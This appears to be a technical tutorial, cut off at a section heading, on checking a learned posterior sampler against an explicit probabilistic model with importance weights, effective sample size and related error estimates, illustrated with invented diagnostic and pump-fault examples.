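# Checking a learned posterior sampler by importance weighting

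## The posterior, the inference network and the party that checks it

Importance weighting uses random draws from one probability distribution to learn about another. An outside checker can use it to test a neural network that proposes explanations for data, and need not trust the provider that trained the network. The checker measures how far the network's proposals depart from an explicit probabilistic model and corrects the answers based on them.

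### Explanations and their probabilities

A latent-variable model describes how something observed, x, arises from something unobserved, z. Take a patient with a cough who has exactly one of three illnesses. The illness is z, and the observation x is a high fever. The prior, p(z), is the probability of each illness before anyone takes a temperature. The likelihood, p(x | z), is the probability of a high fever in a person with that illness. Multiplying them gives the joint density, p(x, z), which in a discrete case like this one is simply a probability. With invented figures:

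| Illness | Prior | Likelihood of high fever | Joint | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.40 |
| Flu | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| Pneumonia | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.015 | 0.15 |

The joint column adds up to 0.10, which is the probability of a high fever whatever its cause. This is called the marginal likelihood, p(x), or the evidence. Dividing each joint value by p(x) gives the posterior, p(z | x), the model's distribution over illnesses given the fever. The division preserves the ratios between the values, so the joint is enough to show that flu is three times as probable as pneumonia given the fever.

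The sum is trivial with three illnesses. Morris (2013), in *Recognition Networks for Approximate Inference in BN2O Networks*, used a more realistically sized diagnostic model, patterned after a standard medical benchmark, with about 600 diseases and 4,000 possible findings. Any combination of diseases may be present. To score one combination, a computer multiplies some 4,600 numbers, one for each disease and one for each finding. Computing the marginal likelihood by direct summation would require doing this for all 2^600 combinations, a number with 181 digits. The Quickscore algorithm exploits special structure in the original benchmark to compute exact disease probabilities, but it became unusable when Morris added variables recording which findings a doctor had reported.

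No general shortcut is likely, because Cooper showed in 1990 that exact inference in networks of this kind is NP-hard, and Dagum and Luby showed in 1993 that approximating the answer to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard too. *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model* (2011) summarizes both results. When the explanations are continuous, the sum becomes an integral with as many dimensions as the model has parameters, which is why *Machine learning assisted Bayesian model comparison* (2021) treats the marginal likelihood as a computational problem in its own right.

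### Training once instead of sampling afresh

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the sum. It moves through the possible explanations in random steps, decides whether to keep each step by comparing joint densities, and in the long run visits each explanation in proportion to its posterior probability. This can take a very long time, and when the posterior has several separate peaks, or modes, a chain may need exponentially more time to reach them all (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023, *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*). The chain must also be run again for each new x.

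An inference network, q(z | x), does most of that work in advance, during training. Statisticians call this amortization, because the work of training the network once is spread over all later observations. The trained network takes any x and returns a distribution over z that a computer can sample immediately. Morris's version had one output per disease, the probability that the disease was present. Many later ones are normalizing flows, which pass random noise through a chain of invertible functions, so that the density of every draw can be computed. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) report in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* that analysing one black-hole merger with a conventional sampler and a detailed signal model takes several months. Their trained network, DINGO, typically returns its first draws in under a minute.

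### Two directions of divergence

What those draws are worth depends partly on what the training rewarded. Most training objectives reduce a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how one distribution differs from another, and it comes in two directions:

KL(q||p) = the average, over z drawn from q(z | x), of log [q(z | x) / p(z | x)]

KL(p||q) = the average, over z drawn from p(z | x), of log [p(z | x) / q(z | x)]

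Both are zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, but they penalize different mistakes. Suppose a network gives pneumonia zero probability in the example above and keeps the other two illnesses in the right proportion, 47% to 53%. Then KL(q||p) is −log 0.85, or about 0.16 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while KL(p||q) is infinite because its average includes pneumonia. KL(q||p) stays small even when the network omits much of the posterior. If a network drops half of the posterior and reproduces the other half perfectly, its KL(q||p) is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

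Variational inference minimizes KL(q||p), also known as the reverse KL. It does so through an identity that Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, use to analyse such networks:

log p(x) = the average, over z drawn from q, of log [p(x, z) / q(z | x)] + KL(q||p)

The average on the right is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. For a fixed model, the left side does not depend on the network, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. Computing the ELBO takes only the joint and the network's own draws, so a mode that the network never samples contributes nothing to the training signal. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) shows that even normalizing flows lose modes, although they are flexible enough to represent several. In *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, Sheng, Wu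 and González-Sanz (2025) studied the simplest family of approximations, in which all variables are independent. They proved that when a target mixes well-separated components, the best approximation can put most of its mass near one of them, depending on how the components lie relative to each other, and more training would not help in that case. One remedy is to start with a flattened target, whose modes run together, and sharpen it gradually. In the experiments of *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026), this recovered all modes reliably only when the starting temperature and the speed of cooling were carefully balanced.

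The other direction, KL(p||q) or the forward KL, is an average over the posterior, which nobody can sample. Le, Baydin and Wood (2016), in *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*, avoid the need for posterior draws by also averaging the divergence over observations that the model generates. Up to a constant, the result is the average of −log q(z | x) over simulated pairs. The provider therefore repeatedly draws an explanation from the prior, simulates an observation from it, and trains the network to give the true explanation a high density. This method is called neural posterior estimation in the literature on simulators, and DINGO was trained with it. The loss is large whenever the simulations include an explanation that the network leaves out, so the network tends to spread over the posterior and, if training stops early, beyond it. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024),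 in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, regard this as erring in the right direction, since reweighting can usually correct for excess draws when z has few or moderately many dimensions.

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) fit neither description without qualification. They build an object such as a graph step by step and learn to produce each object with probability proportional to a given score. A common training objective, trajectory balance, penalizes the squared log ratio between the network's probability for a sequence of steps and its target. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) proved that when the training sequences come from the network itself, the expected gradient for the sampler equals that of the reverse KL over whole sequences, up to a factor of two. This equivalence no longer holds when the sequences come from another source, such as a more exploratory version of the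 network. In the paper's experiments, such exploration helped when the target had many modes. A checker who knows only that the provider used trajectory balance therefore cannot tell which bias to expect.

The reverse KL can still be the better choice for prediction. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025) trained networks in both directions and compared predictions made from their draws. On a one-dimensional nonlinear regression task, with a transformer and a normalizing flow, the forward KL gave a prediction loss of 16.1 and the reverse KL 0.39, close to the 0.37 of a good MCMC sampler. A few modes may be enough to predict well, whereas a network that spreads its probability between modes draws many parameter settings that fit the data poorly. Coverage matters more for importance weighting, which can give a poor draw a low weight but cannot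 correct for a mode the network never samples.

### Where the network goes wrong

Dax and colleagues give three reasons why a network's draws may deviate from the posterior: too little training, too little expressiveness, and observations unlike those in the training data. Limited expressiveness is easiest to see in a network like Morris's, which treats diseases as independent given the findings. Suppose the findings imply that a patient has either flu or pneumonia, with equal probability and never both. At best, such a network gives each disease its correct probability of 50%, and therefore assigns a 25% probability to having both and 25% to having neither.

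Cremer and colleagues measured how much of the error comes from this source. They split KL(q||p) into an approximation gap, which remains even after fitting the best member of the distribution family to each x individually, and an amortization gap, the further loss from using one shared network for all x. In models of handwritten digits (MNIST) with independent Gaussian variables, the approximation gap was 1.43 nats and the amortization gap was 1.34. In models of coarsened photographs (CIFAR-10), they were 14.75 and 37.47. A more flexible family reduced the approximation gap on the photographs to 1.60 nats, but the amortization gap rose to 42.12. A larger network reduced the amortization gap somewhat, from 4.22 to 3.09 on images of clothing. All these figures come from training images, so they include no error from unfamiliar inputs. Losing half of the posterior adds only 0.69 nats, a quarter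 of the total gap on the digits, the easiest data, so a provider who watches only the ELBO could easily overlook it.

No comparable measurement exists for unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues note that a network trained on simulations has no guarantees or known error bounds on data that the model would not have produced. Mittal and colleagues point out that training with the reverse KL can use observations from any source, including real ones, while the practical form of the forward KL needs observations simulated by the model.

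### Hard to find, cheap to score

The check relies on the fact that scoring a proposed explanation is easier than finding a good one. Morris had already used this fact. He could not compute exact posteriors, so he took the diagnoses that each method ranked highest and scored them by their joint probability with the findings. This is valid because the joint equals the posterior times p(x), and p(x) is the same for every diagnosis of the same patient. He had simulated the findings from a known diagnosis, so he could also compare the scores with the score of that true diagnosis.

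Importance weighting adds the network's density to this comparison. For each draw, the checker divides the joint, p(x, z), by q(z | x). If the network matches the posterior exactly, every ratio equals p(x), so scatter among the ratios shows how far off the network is. The checker doesn't have to repeat the provider's training or search for explanations from scratch.

Weighting can still take substantial computation, though. With their most detailed signal model, Dax and colleagues needed about 10 hours on 64 processor cores to weight 100,000 draws for one merger, or more than 20 core-seconds per draw. That is still far less than the months conventional sampling would take, and because the draws are independent, adding processors shortens the wait. A more serious limit is that the scores compare only proposed explanations, so a good explanation that the network never proposes gets no score.

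### The model and the world

A checker who finds q(z | x) close to p(z | x) has learned that the network does what the model implies. The weights cannot replace outside evidence on whether the model describes the world. The check descends directly from the diagnostic in *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018), where Yao, Vehtari and colleagues likewise ask only whether an approximation is close enough to the true posterior to replace it.

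In Morris's medical case, a network could reproduce the benchmark's posterior perfectly, pass any comparison with its joint density, and still misjudge patients. The benchmark treats an unreported finding as uninformative, but in practice a finding that nobody mentions is more likely to be absent. By the benchmark's statistics, a fully examined patient should have at least ten times as many negative findings as positive ones. In the patient cases used for testing, the two kinds were roughly equal in number, because doctors look for abnormalities and report them.

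Unfamiliar data can cause both kinds of failure at once, which makes them easy to confuse. In *BayesFlow 2*, a paper on a software library for inference networks, Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) note that a converged MCMC chain returns the posterior of the assumed model even if that model describes reality poorly, whereas a network may depart from this posterior when real data differ from its simulations. The network's output may then not correspond to any coherent use of the model. For example, a gravitational-wave detector may record a burst of instrument noise that the signal model leaves out. The model still has a definite posterior for that recording, and reweighting may recover it from a network that got it wrong, but this posterior would still rest on a wrong description of the noise.

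### From neutron shields to trained networks

Importance weighting is older than any of these networks. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, found the classical formula for importance sampling in a June 1949 report by Herman Kahn, who was studying how neutrons and gamma rays weaken in thick shields. Kahn proposed sampling the important regions more often than they would occur naturally and correcting for this with a ratio of densities. He and Gerald Goertzel first called the method "quota sampling"; the name "importance sampling" appeared in print in 1950. The aim at the time was to get a more precise answer from the same number of simulated particles. According to *Computing Bayes* (2022), Hammersley and Handscomb still presented it that way in 1964, without stressing that it removes the need to draw from the posterior directly, which later mattered most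 to Bayesians. In 1989, Geweke supplied the conditions under which the reweighted estimates converge.

The method then depended on finding a good distribution to draw from, and neural networks could provide one. Le and colleagues trained a network specifically for this purpose, an approach they trace back to the "wake-sleep" algorithm of 1995. They used the weights to get accurate answers from an imperfect network. Yao and colleagues also used the weights to judge how good the approximation was, and Dax and colleagues did both with a trained network, correcting its draws and flagging the events on which it had failed. Li and colleagues built the check into a routine procedure that weights the network's draws if a dataset looks unlike the training simulations, and falls back on MCMC if the weights are too uneven.

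## What the checker must be given

The ratio of the joint to the network's density, w = p(x, z) / q(z | x), is the draw's importance weight. A short calculation explains why these weights carry information about the posterior. For any function f of the explanation, the average of w · f(z) over draws from q is

∫ q(z | x) · [p(x, z) / q(z | x)] · f(z) dz = ∫ p(x, z) · f(z) dz

With f = 1, the right side is p(x). The cancellation works only if the joint is the same function throughout, the draws come from q, the denominator is the density of that same q, and q is positive wherever the posterior has mass.

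### A joint that stays fixed

The checker must be able to compute p(x, z) for any z, and the provider must have trained the network for that same function. In the sciences this function is often a long program, and a written description of it can mislead. In *Flow Matching for Atmospheric Retrieval of Exoplanets*, Gebhard, Wildberger and colleagues (2024) trained networks to infer a planet's atmosphere from its spectrum and rebuilt an earlier study's setup for comparison. A misprint in that study's journal version gave a noise level ten times too small. The meaning of two cloud parameters had also changed between versions of the simulation library. A checker working from the printed description would have tested the network against a different posterior. The provider and checker therefore need to agree on the code, its version and the data in advance.

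The joint may lack a constant factor, but only one that does not depend on the latent variables z, as *Bridging Stochastic Flow Maps and Boltzmann Generators with Normalizing Flows* (2026) notes. Omitting such a factor rescales all weights equally, which shifts the estimate of p(x) but does not change weighted averages. Omitting a factor that depends on z distorts both. For example, if z includes the noise level σ, the Gaussian likelihood must keep its factor of 1/σ for every data point, which code written for a known σ often leaves out. For a spectrum with 379 wavelength bins, as in the exoplanet study, the omission would wrongly favour an explanation with twice the noise by a factor of 2^379, or about 10^114.

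The missing factor is sometimes too hard to compute. A Markov random field, for example, scores combinations of neighbouring variables such as pixels, and its normalizing constant depends on the parameters and is usually intractable. *MLE-induced Likelihood for Markov Random Fields* (2018) describes ways to use simulated data to estimate or cancel the ratio of two such constants.

### Who draws and who computes the density

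The checker should run the network with random seeds chosen after the provider has frozen it. In the fever example, the posterior is 40% cold, 45% flu and 15% pneumonia. Suppose the network draws them 60%, 35% and 5% of the time. The weights are then 0.067, 0.129 and 0.30, and they average 0.10 over the network's draws, which is the correct p(x). If the provider passes on only the flu draws, every weight is 0.129. Identical weights normally indicate a perfect network, but here the estimate of p(x) is 29% too high and the draws include no colds or pneumonia. The checker could notice this because flu came up every time, although the network gives it a probability of only 35%. Selection is much harder to spot when the draws have many dimensions and no two are alike. A provider can also select more subtly, for example by trying a thousand seeds and submitting the batch with the most even weights.

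The checker should also compute the density of each draw from the network itself, because a provider who knows the joint could report a multiple of p(x, z) instead, which would make all the weights equal. The checker can test the density values with any normalized distribution g(z) that is positive only where q is. If the values are correct, the average of g(z) / q(z | x) over the network's draws must be 1. Suppose 60% of the draws from the network above are colds, but its provider reports the posterior's 40% as the network's probability of a cold. If g puts all its probability on a cold, the average is 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 instead of 1. With many dimensions, g has to resemble q closely or the average becomes too noisy to use.

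The remaining condition is that q must be positive wherever the posterior is. If it is zero in part of that region, the integral above omits that part and the estimate of p(x) is too low. With access to the code, the checker can look for causes of hard zeros, such as a sampling setting that discards improbable options or an output range narrower than the prior's. The code does not reveal regions where q is positive but so small that, in practice, no draw will land there.

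### Networks with an exact density

For a normalizing flow with invertible map φ from noise to z, the density follows from the change-of-variables formula:

q(z | x) = q₀(φ⁻¹(z)) · |det dφ⁻¹/dz|

Here q₀ is the density of the noise, and the determinant measures how much the inverse map stretches or squeezes volume near z. Designers usually restrict the map so that this determinant is easy to compute. On one graphics processor, the flow that Gebhard and colleagues trained took 1.161 seconds to produce 65,536 draws and 1.163 seconds to produce both the draws and their densities.

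An autoregressive network builds z one piece at a time, as a language model does with text, and the density is the product of the probabilities of the successive pieces. These must be the probabilities the sampler used, after any temperature or truncation is applied. If several routes lead to the same z, as when a GFlowNet can assemble a graph in different orders, the product gives the probability of only one route. q(z | x) is then the sum over all routes, which may be intractable.

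### Densities from numerical integration

A continuous-time flow moves each noise value z₀ along a learned velocity field v until it arrives at a draw z₁. Its log density is

log q(z₁ | x) = log q₀(z₀) − ∫ div v dt

where the divergence, div v, measures how fast the field spreads nearby points apart. A computer has to approximate the integral in steps. The continuous-time flow in the exoplanet study needed 16 seconds for 65,536 draws and 258 seconds for their densities.

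Much of the work on this problem comes from molecular physics, where researchers sample molecular configurations using a network with importance weights, a combination called a Boltzmann generator. The energy function takes the place of the joint. Rehman, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025) report in *FALCON* that fixed-size steps are good enough for sampling but systematically overestimate the density. Their adaptive solver took about 200 steps. Computing the exact divergence at each step takes roughly one network evaluation per dimension.

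Hutchinson's estimator takes less computation because it replaces the exact divergence with an average over random probes. Its estimate of the log density is right on average, but the weight contains the exponential of that estimate, so random error biases the weight. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, it inflates the average weight by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. The inflation cancels from weighted averages if the error is equally large for all draws. Otherwise, draws with noisier density estimates get too much influence.

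Hoffmann, Schebek and colleagues (2026), in *Boltzmann Generators for Condensed Matter via Riemannian Flow Matching*, measured this bias on a model of ice with 512 particles. Even with 256 probes per step, their estimate of the free energy, a rescaled log normalizing constant, was too low. They then estimated the variance of the error for each draw and subtracted half that variance from its log weight. With this correction, 16 probes were enough for an accuracy of about 10⁻⁴. With fewer, they underestimated the variance, so the correction was too small. *Flow Perturbation++* (2026) avoids the exponential by estimating the determinant itself without bias, provided certain derivatives are exact.

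Rehman and colleagues point out that the maps learned by newer networks that need only a few steps may not be invertible before training has fully converged, and the change-of-variables formula requires an invertible map. If two noise values lead to the same z, the formula counts only one of them, so the density is too low and the weight too high. They add a training penalty that pushes the map towards invertibility. *Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps* (2026) instead trains a network to predict the density along with the draw. Any error in the predicted density causes an error in the weight, so the checker should compare some of the predictions with densities computed by careful integration.

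Diffusion models, which produce a draw by gradually removing noise, can run either with fresh randomness at every step or along a deterministic path whose density the formula above gives. According to *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026), the two methods produce the same distribution only if the network has learned the score (the gradient of the log density) exactly. A checker who draws with the random method therefore must not divide by the density of the deterministic one.

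### Fitting a second model to the draws

Some samplers, such as MCMC chains and networks that refine their answer over many iterations, return draws without densities. The checker can train a normalizing flow, r(z), on a large batch of draws for the observation in question, draw new samples from r, and weight them using r's density. Dax and colleagues did this for a version of DINGO whose density is unavailable because it samples iteratively. The corrected answers are valid under the same conditions as before, with r in place of q. They remain valid even if the provider hand-picked the original batch, as long as r still covers the posterior.

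The weights now test r, the distribution fitted to the sampler's draws, rather than the sampler itself. Nearly equal weights suggest that r is close to the posterior, at least where r's draws fall, but they are evidence about the original sampler only to the extent that r matches it. Uneven weights may come from a bad sampler or a bad fit. If the batch of original draws misses a mode, r will probably miss it too. Keeping the original draws and dividing by r's density is also a mistake, because every error in the fit then affects the answer.

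### Weights on an extended space

The alternative is to include the sampler's internal randomness, u, in the calculation. This works if the checker can record u and evaluate the joint density q(u, z | x) of everything that happened in a run, even though q(z | x) alone is intractable. The checker chooses any normalized distribution h(u | z), a guess at which internal choices led to z, and computes

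w = p(x, z) · h(u | z) / q(u, z | x)

Averaging w · f(z) over runs of the sampler cancels q(u, z | x) and leaves

∫∫ p(x, z) · h(u | z) · f(z) du dz = ∫ p(x, z) · f(z) dz

because h integrates to 1 over u for every z. The result is the same as with ordinary weights, and it holds for a bad guess as well as a good one, provided that q(u, z | x) is positive wherever p(x, z) · h(u | z) is. *Recursive Monte Carlo and Variational Inference with Auxiliary Variables* (2022) describes the same construction as an unbiased estimate of 1/q(z | x), multiplied by the joint. If h has hidden randomness of its own, the checker can apply the trick again one level down.

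A bad guess makes the weights more uneven. Suppose a sampler for the fever example tosses a hidden coin. After heads it draws a cold, flu or pneumonia with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%, and after tails with 20%, 60% and 20%. Overall it matches the posterior exactly, so every ordinary weight would be 0.10. If the checker sets h to 50% for each side of the coin, whatever the illness, the weights range from 0.067 to 0.20. They still average 0.10, but the sample efficiency is 83%. The efficiency would be 100% if h gave the true probability of heads for each illness, which is 75% for a cold. In the long run, extended weights can make a sampler look worse than it is but never better. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of samplers, therefore warns against comparing scores between methods with and without internal variables.

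For a diffusion model run with fresh randomness, u is the whole sequence of intermediate states. Each step has a known Gaussian density, and the process that adds noise to data supplies h. Zhang, Midgley and Hernández-Lobato (2025), in *Efficient and Unbiased Sampling from Boltzmann Distributions via Variance-Tuned Diffusion Models*, found that the effective sample size collapses with a finite number of untuned steps. By tuning only the amount and shape of the noise at each step, they reached sample efficiencies of about 80% and 35% on toy systems of 4 and 13 particles, and 3.5% on a small molecule, alanine dipeptide. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2017), in *AIDE*, say the idea is valid for MCMC but not yet practical, because it is hard to guess how a chain that started far from the posterior reached its final state.

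### Traps in the computation

Densities of large datasets do not fit into floating-point numbers. For GW150914, the first gravitational wave detected, Dax and colleagues estimated a log evidence of −15,831.87, which makes p(x) about 10^−6876. The smallest positive number in standard double precision is about 10^−324, so a direct calculation would return zero for every weight. The checker should compute each log weight by adding and subtracting log densities, subtract the largest log weight from every log weight before exponentiating, and add that maximum back when reporting log p(x).

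The joint and q must also refer to the same variables. Suppose a network draws the logarithm of a black hole's mass, while the joint is a density over the mass itself. The checker then has to divide the network's density by the mass. Without this division, the weights would favour a black hole of 10 solar masses over one of 120 by a factor of 12. Priors can cause the same error. The exoplanet simulator takes some temperatures as fractions of the temperature in a neighbouring layer, and a uniform prior on those fractions is not uniform on the temperatures.

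A single badly learned variable can spoil otherwise good weights. DINGO often failed to learn the phase of the gravitational wave and returned the prior for it, although the other 14 parameters usually constrain the phase tightly. The phase is of little physical interest, but the likelihood depends on it. Dax and colleagues therefore discarded the network's phase, evaluated the likelihood on a grid of 5,001 phases for each draw, and sampled a new phase from the resulting distribution. They reused parts of the simulated wave, so this took little more computation than one likelihood evaluation. The density of the new phase must be included in q, and the weights then test the network and the grid together.

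### Working with less

Sometimes the checker can only estimate the joint. If the estimate is right on average, the weights remain valid, because its randomness acts as one more internal variable. If only its logarithm is right on average, as when a log-likelihood is computed on a random tenth of the data and multiplied by ten, the bias that Hoffmann and colleagues had to correct returns. Either kind of noise makes the network look worse. With a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1 in the log joint, a perfect network would show a sample efficiency of 37%, and with a standard deviation of 3, only 0.012%. The checker cannot tell from a single estimate per draw how much of the scatter comes from the network, but repeating the estimate at the same z measures the noise.

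If the checker has draws and the joint but not the sampler's density q, it can still rank the proposed explanations, as Morris did with diagnoses. If z has only a few possible values, the checker can get a usable estimate of q by counting the draws. Otherwise it has to fit a second model to estimate q, and it learns nothing definite about the original network's efficiency.

A checker that can simulate from the model but cannot evaluate the joint cannot compute importance weights. It can still test calibration by simulating many observations from known parameter values and recording, for each one, the share of the network's draws that fall below the true value. For a calibrated network, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Gebhard and colleagues ran this test on 500 simulated spectra, one parameter at a time, and their networks did well. The test measures average behaviour on simulated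 data, so a network that ignored the observation and always returned the prior would pass. It cannot show whether the network's answer for one particular observation is correct.

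## Computing the corrected answer and its effective sample size

Once the checker has a weight for every draw, the plain average of the weights estimates the marginal likelihood, p(x). A weighted average of any quantity that depends on z, such as the probability of an accident, estimates that quantity's posterior mean under the model. The precision of both estimates depends on how uneven the weights are, and the precision of the second also depends on which draws have the large weights.

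### A pump with three possible faults

An engineer notices a new vibration in a pump and wants to know how likely the pump is to cause harm if it runs for another week. The model allows three hypotheses. With invented figures:

| Hypothesis | Joint | Posterior | Network | Weight | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose mounting | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.086 | 1% |
| Worn bearing | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.107 | 5% |
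| Cracked shaft | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.500 | 90% |

The joint values add up to p(x) = 0.10. Averaging the chance of harm over the posterior gives 0.60 × 1% + 0.30 × 5% + 0.10 × 90% = 11.1%. Using the network's probabilities instead gives only 3.9%, because the network draws a cracked shaft a fifth as often as it should.

Suppose the checker takes 1,000 draws and gets the three hypotheses 700, 280 and 20 times, exactly as often as expected. The weights in the three groups add up to 60, 30 and 10, so the average weight is 100 / 1,000 = 0.10, which is p(x). The weighted chance of harm is (60 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.90) / 100, or 11.1%. This matches the model's answer, even though the network's own estimate was too low by a factor of nearly three. The counts in real batches vary, so the checker also needs to estimate how much the corrected answer varies from batch to batch.

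### Estimating the marginal likelihood

For S independent draws with weights w₁ to w_S, the estimate of the marginal likelihood is

p̂(x) = (w₁ + … + w_S) / S

Each weight has expected value p(x) over the network's draws, so this estimate is unbiased for any S, provided the network's density is positive wherever the posterior density is. The estimate's error depends on the variance of v = w / p(x), the ratio of the posterior density to the network's density. Over the network's draws, v has mean 1. If ρ is the mean of v² over the same draws, the variance of v is ρ − 1 and the relative standard error of p̂(x) is √((ρ − 1)/S).

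The checker can estimate ρ as S times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. This estimate equals 1/e, where e is the sample efficiency. Substituting 1/e for ρ gives a relative error of √((1 − e)/(S·e)).

For large datasets the checker will report log p(x). Dax and colleagues derive its error by writing p̂(x) as p(x)·(1 + δ) and expanding the logarithm, which gives log p(x) + δ − δ²/2. The relative error δ averages zero, so the middle term contributes scatter and the last one a small downward bias:

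standard error of log p̂(x) ≈ √((1 − e)/(S·e))

bias of log p̂(x) ≈ −(1 − e)/(2·S·e)

For the pump, ρ is 0.60²/0.70 + 0.30²/0.28 + 0.10²/0.02 = 1.336, so the sample efficiency is 75%. With 1,000 draws, the log evidence has a standard error of 0.018 and a bias of −0.00017. Even at an efficiency of 10%, the 100,000 draws per event that Dax and colleagues used would give a standard error of 0.0095 and a bias of −0.000045. The bias shrinks as 1/S and the standard error only as 1/√S, so the bias soon becomes negligible compared with the standard error as S grows.

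### Why dividing by the sum of the weights works

Let f(z) be the quantity of interest, here the chance of harm under each hypothesis, and let μ be its average over the posterior. The checker usually doesn't know p(x), so it divides by the sum of the weights instead. This gives the self-normalized estimate:

μ̂ = (w₁f(z₁) + … + w_S f(z_S)) / (w₁ + … + w_S)

As S grows, the numerator divided by S approaches p(x)·μ and the denominator divided by S approaches p(x), so their ratio approaches μ. The estimate is therefore consistent under the same condition as the estimate of p(x), as Agarwal, Vats and Elvira note in *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling* (2021). A poor network can also meet that condition, but it needs more draws than a good one.

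The estimate has a small bias because it is a ratio of two random quantities. Subtracting μ from both sides gives

μ̂ − μ = (average of v·(f − μ)) / (average of v)

The numerator averages exactly zero. The denominator varies around 1, however, and does so in step with the numerator. In the pump example, a batch with many cracked shafts has a high estimate of harm and also a high total weight. Dividing by the total shrinks upward errors and magnifies downward ones. Expanding 1/(average of v) to first order gives the size of the effect:

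bias of μ̂ ≈ −(1/S) × the average, over the network's draws, of v²·(f − μ)

For the pump this is −0.03 percentage points with 1,000 draws.

In *Importance Sampling*, Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015) proved a guarantee that doesn't rely on expansions. For every S and every function with values between −1 and 1, the bias is at most 12ρ/S and the mean squared error is at most 4ρ/S. A probability varies over half that range, which halves the limits on the bias and the typical error. For the pump, these limits are 0.8 points and 3.7 points. Both are well above the true values because the theorem covers the worst possible question. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) covers posteriors that move steadily away from the proposal. The estimates stay accurate if S grows faster than ρ and break down if it grows more slowly.

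Self-normalizing can give a more precise answer even when p(x) is known. If the engineer knew that p(x) was 0.10 and divided by it, the standard error on the harm probability would be 2.0 points. Dividing by the actual total of the weights instead cancels some of the noise and lowers the standard error to 1.8 points. Agarwal and colleagues also found the self-normalized version less variable in all three of their two-dimensional Gaussian tests. But which version is more precise depends on the question, as Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*.

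### The standard error of the answer

Write w̄ᵢ for a draw's weight divided by the sum of all weights. The standard error is then

SE = √( sum over all draws of w̄ᵢ²·(f(zᵢ) − μ̂)² )

Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) recommend this formula in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* as long as the largest weights are not too extreme. The Pareto k-hat measures how extreme they are. According to Agapiou and colleagues, the error follows a normal distribution for large S if the averages of w² and w²f² are finite. The checker can then report the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% interval.

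In the pump example, each cracked-shaft draw has 0.5% of the total weight and a chance of harm 0.789 above the average. The 20 such draws contribute 20 × 0.005² × 0.789² = 0.000311 to the sum and the other 980 contribute 0.000006, so 2% of the draws account for 98% of the variance. The square root of the total is 0.018, which makes the answer 11.1% with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points.

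### How the effective sample size follows

Kong proposed the effective sample size (ESS) in a 1992 technical report. It answers the question of how many exact posterior draws would give the same precision as the S weighted ones. With exact draws, the variance of the estimate would be Var(f)/S, where Var(f) is the variance of f over the posterior. For the weighted draws, the standard error formula gives, in the limit of large S,

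variance of μ̂ ≈ (1/S) × the posterior average of v·(f − μ)²

The ratio of the two variances, times S, is the ESS. It still depends on f. To remove f, suppose that v and (f − μ)² are uncorrelated over the posterior. The average of their product is then the product of their averages, ρ·Var(f). Var(f) cancels, leaving

ESS ≈ S/ρ, which the checker estimates as (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

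*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) justifies this step on the practical grounds that Var(f) is usually unknown and f differs between applications. Elvira and colleagues, who published the full derivation, are more critical. They quote Kong, Liu and Wong (1994), who admitted that nothing guarantees the neglected term is small but liked that the formula does not involve f. The derivation also ignores the bias of μ̂, which can be large when S is small.

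The estimated ESS always lies between 1 and S. If k weights are equal and all others are zero, it is k. Dividing it by S gives the sample efficiency e, and this has a limit that describes the network itself. The chi-square divergence of the posterior from the network is the average of (v − 1)² over the network's draws, which works out to ρ − 1. Therefore, as S grows,

e → 1/(1 + chi-square divergence)

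An efficiency of 50% corresponds to a divergence of 1, and an efficiency of 1% to a divergence of 99. The pump's divergence is 0.336.

The efficiency e also gives an estimated upper bound on the forward KL divergence, which penalizes a network for missing parts of the posterior. *Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Blechschmidt, Ernst et al., 2026) uses the inequality KL(p||q) ≤ log ρ. Since e estimates 1/ρ, −log e estimates the bound. For the pump, the estimated bound is 0.29 nats and the true divergence is 0.09 nats.

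Efficiency can be low even when no single variable has a large error. Agapiou and colleagues show that if the errors in different variables are independent, the variables' ρ values multiply. A network with 90% efficiency on each variable separately would then have 21% on 15 variables and 0.003% on 100.

The checker can also use the weights to judge the network's uncorrected answers. Blechschmidt and colleagues run through the network's draws in order and move from the current draw to the next with probability w_next / w_current, or with certainty if the next weight is larger. This is a form of MCMC, and it needs no further evaluations of the joint. If the long-run share of accepted moves is a, then the largest difference between the probabilities that the network and the posterior give to any event is between (1 − a)/2 and 1 − a. For the pump, a is 87.8%, so the largest difference is between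 6.1 and 12.2 points. The actual largest difference is 10 points, and the network's answer on harm is off by 7.2 points.

### An effective size for each question

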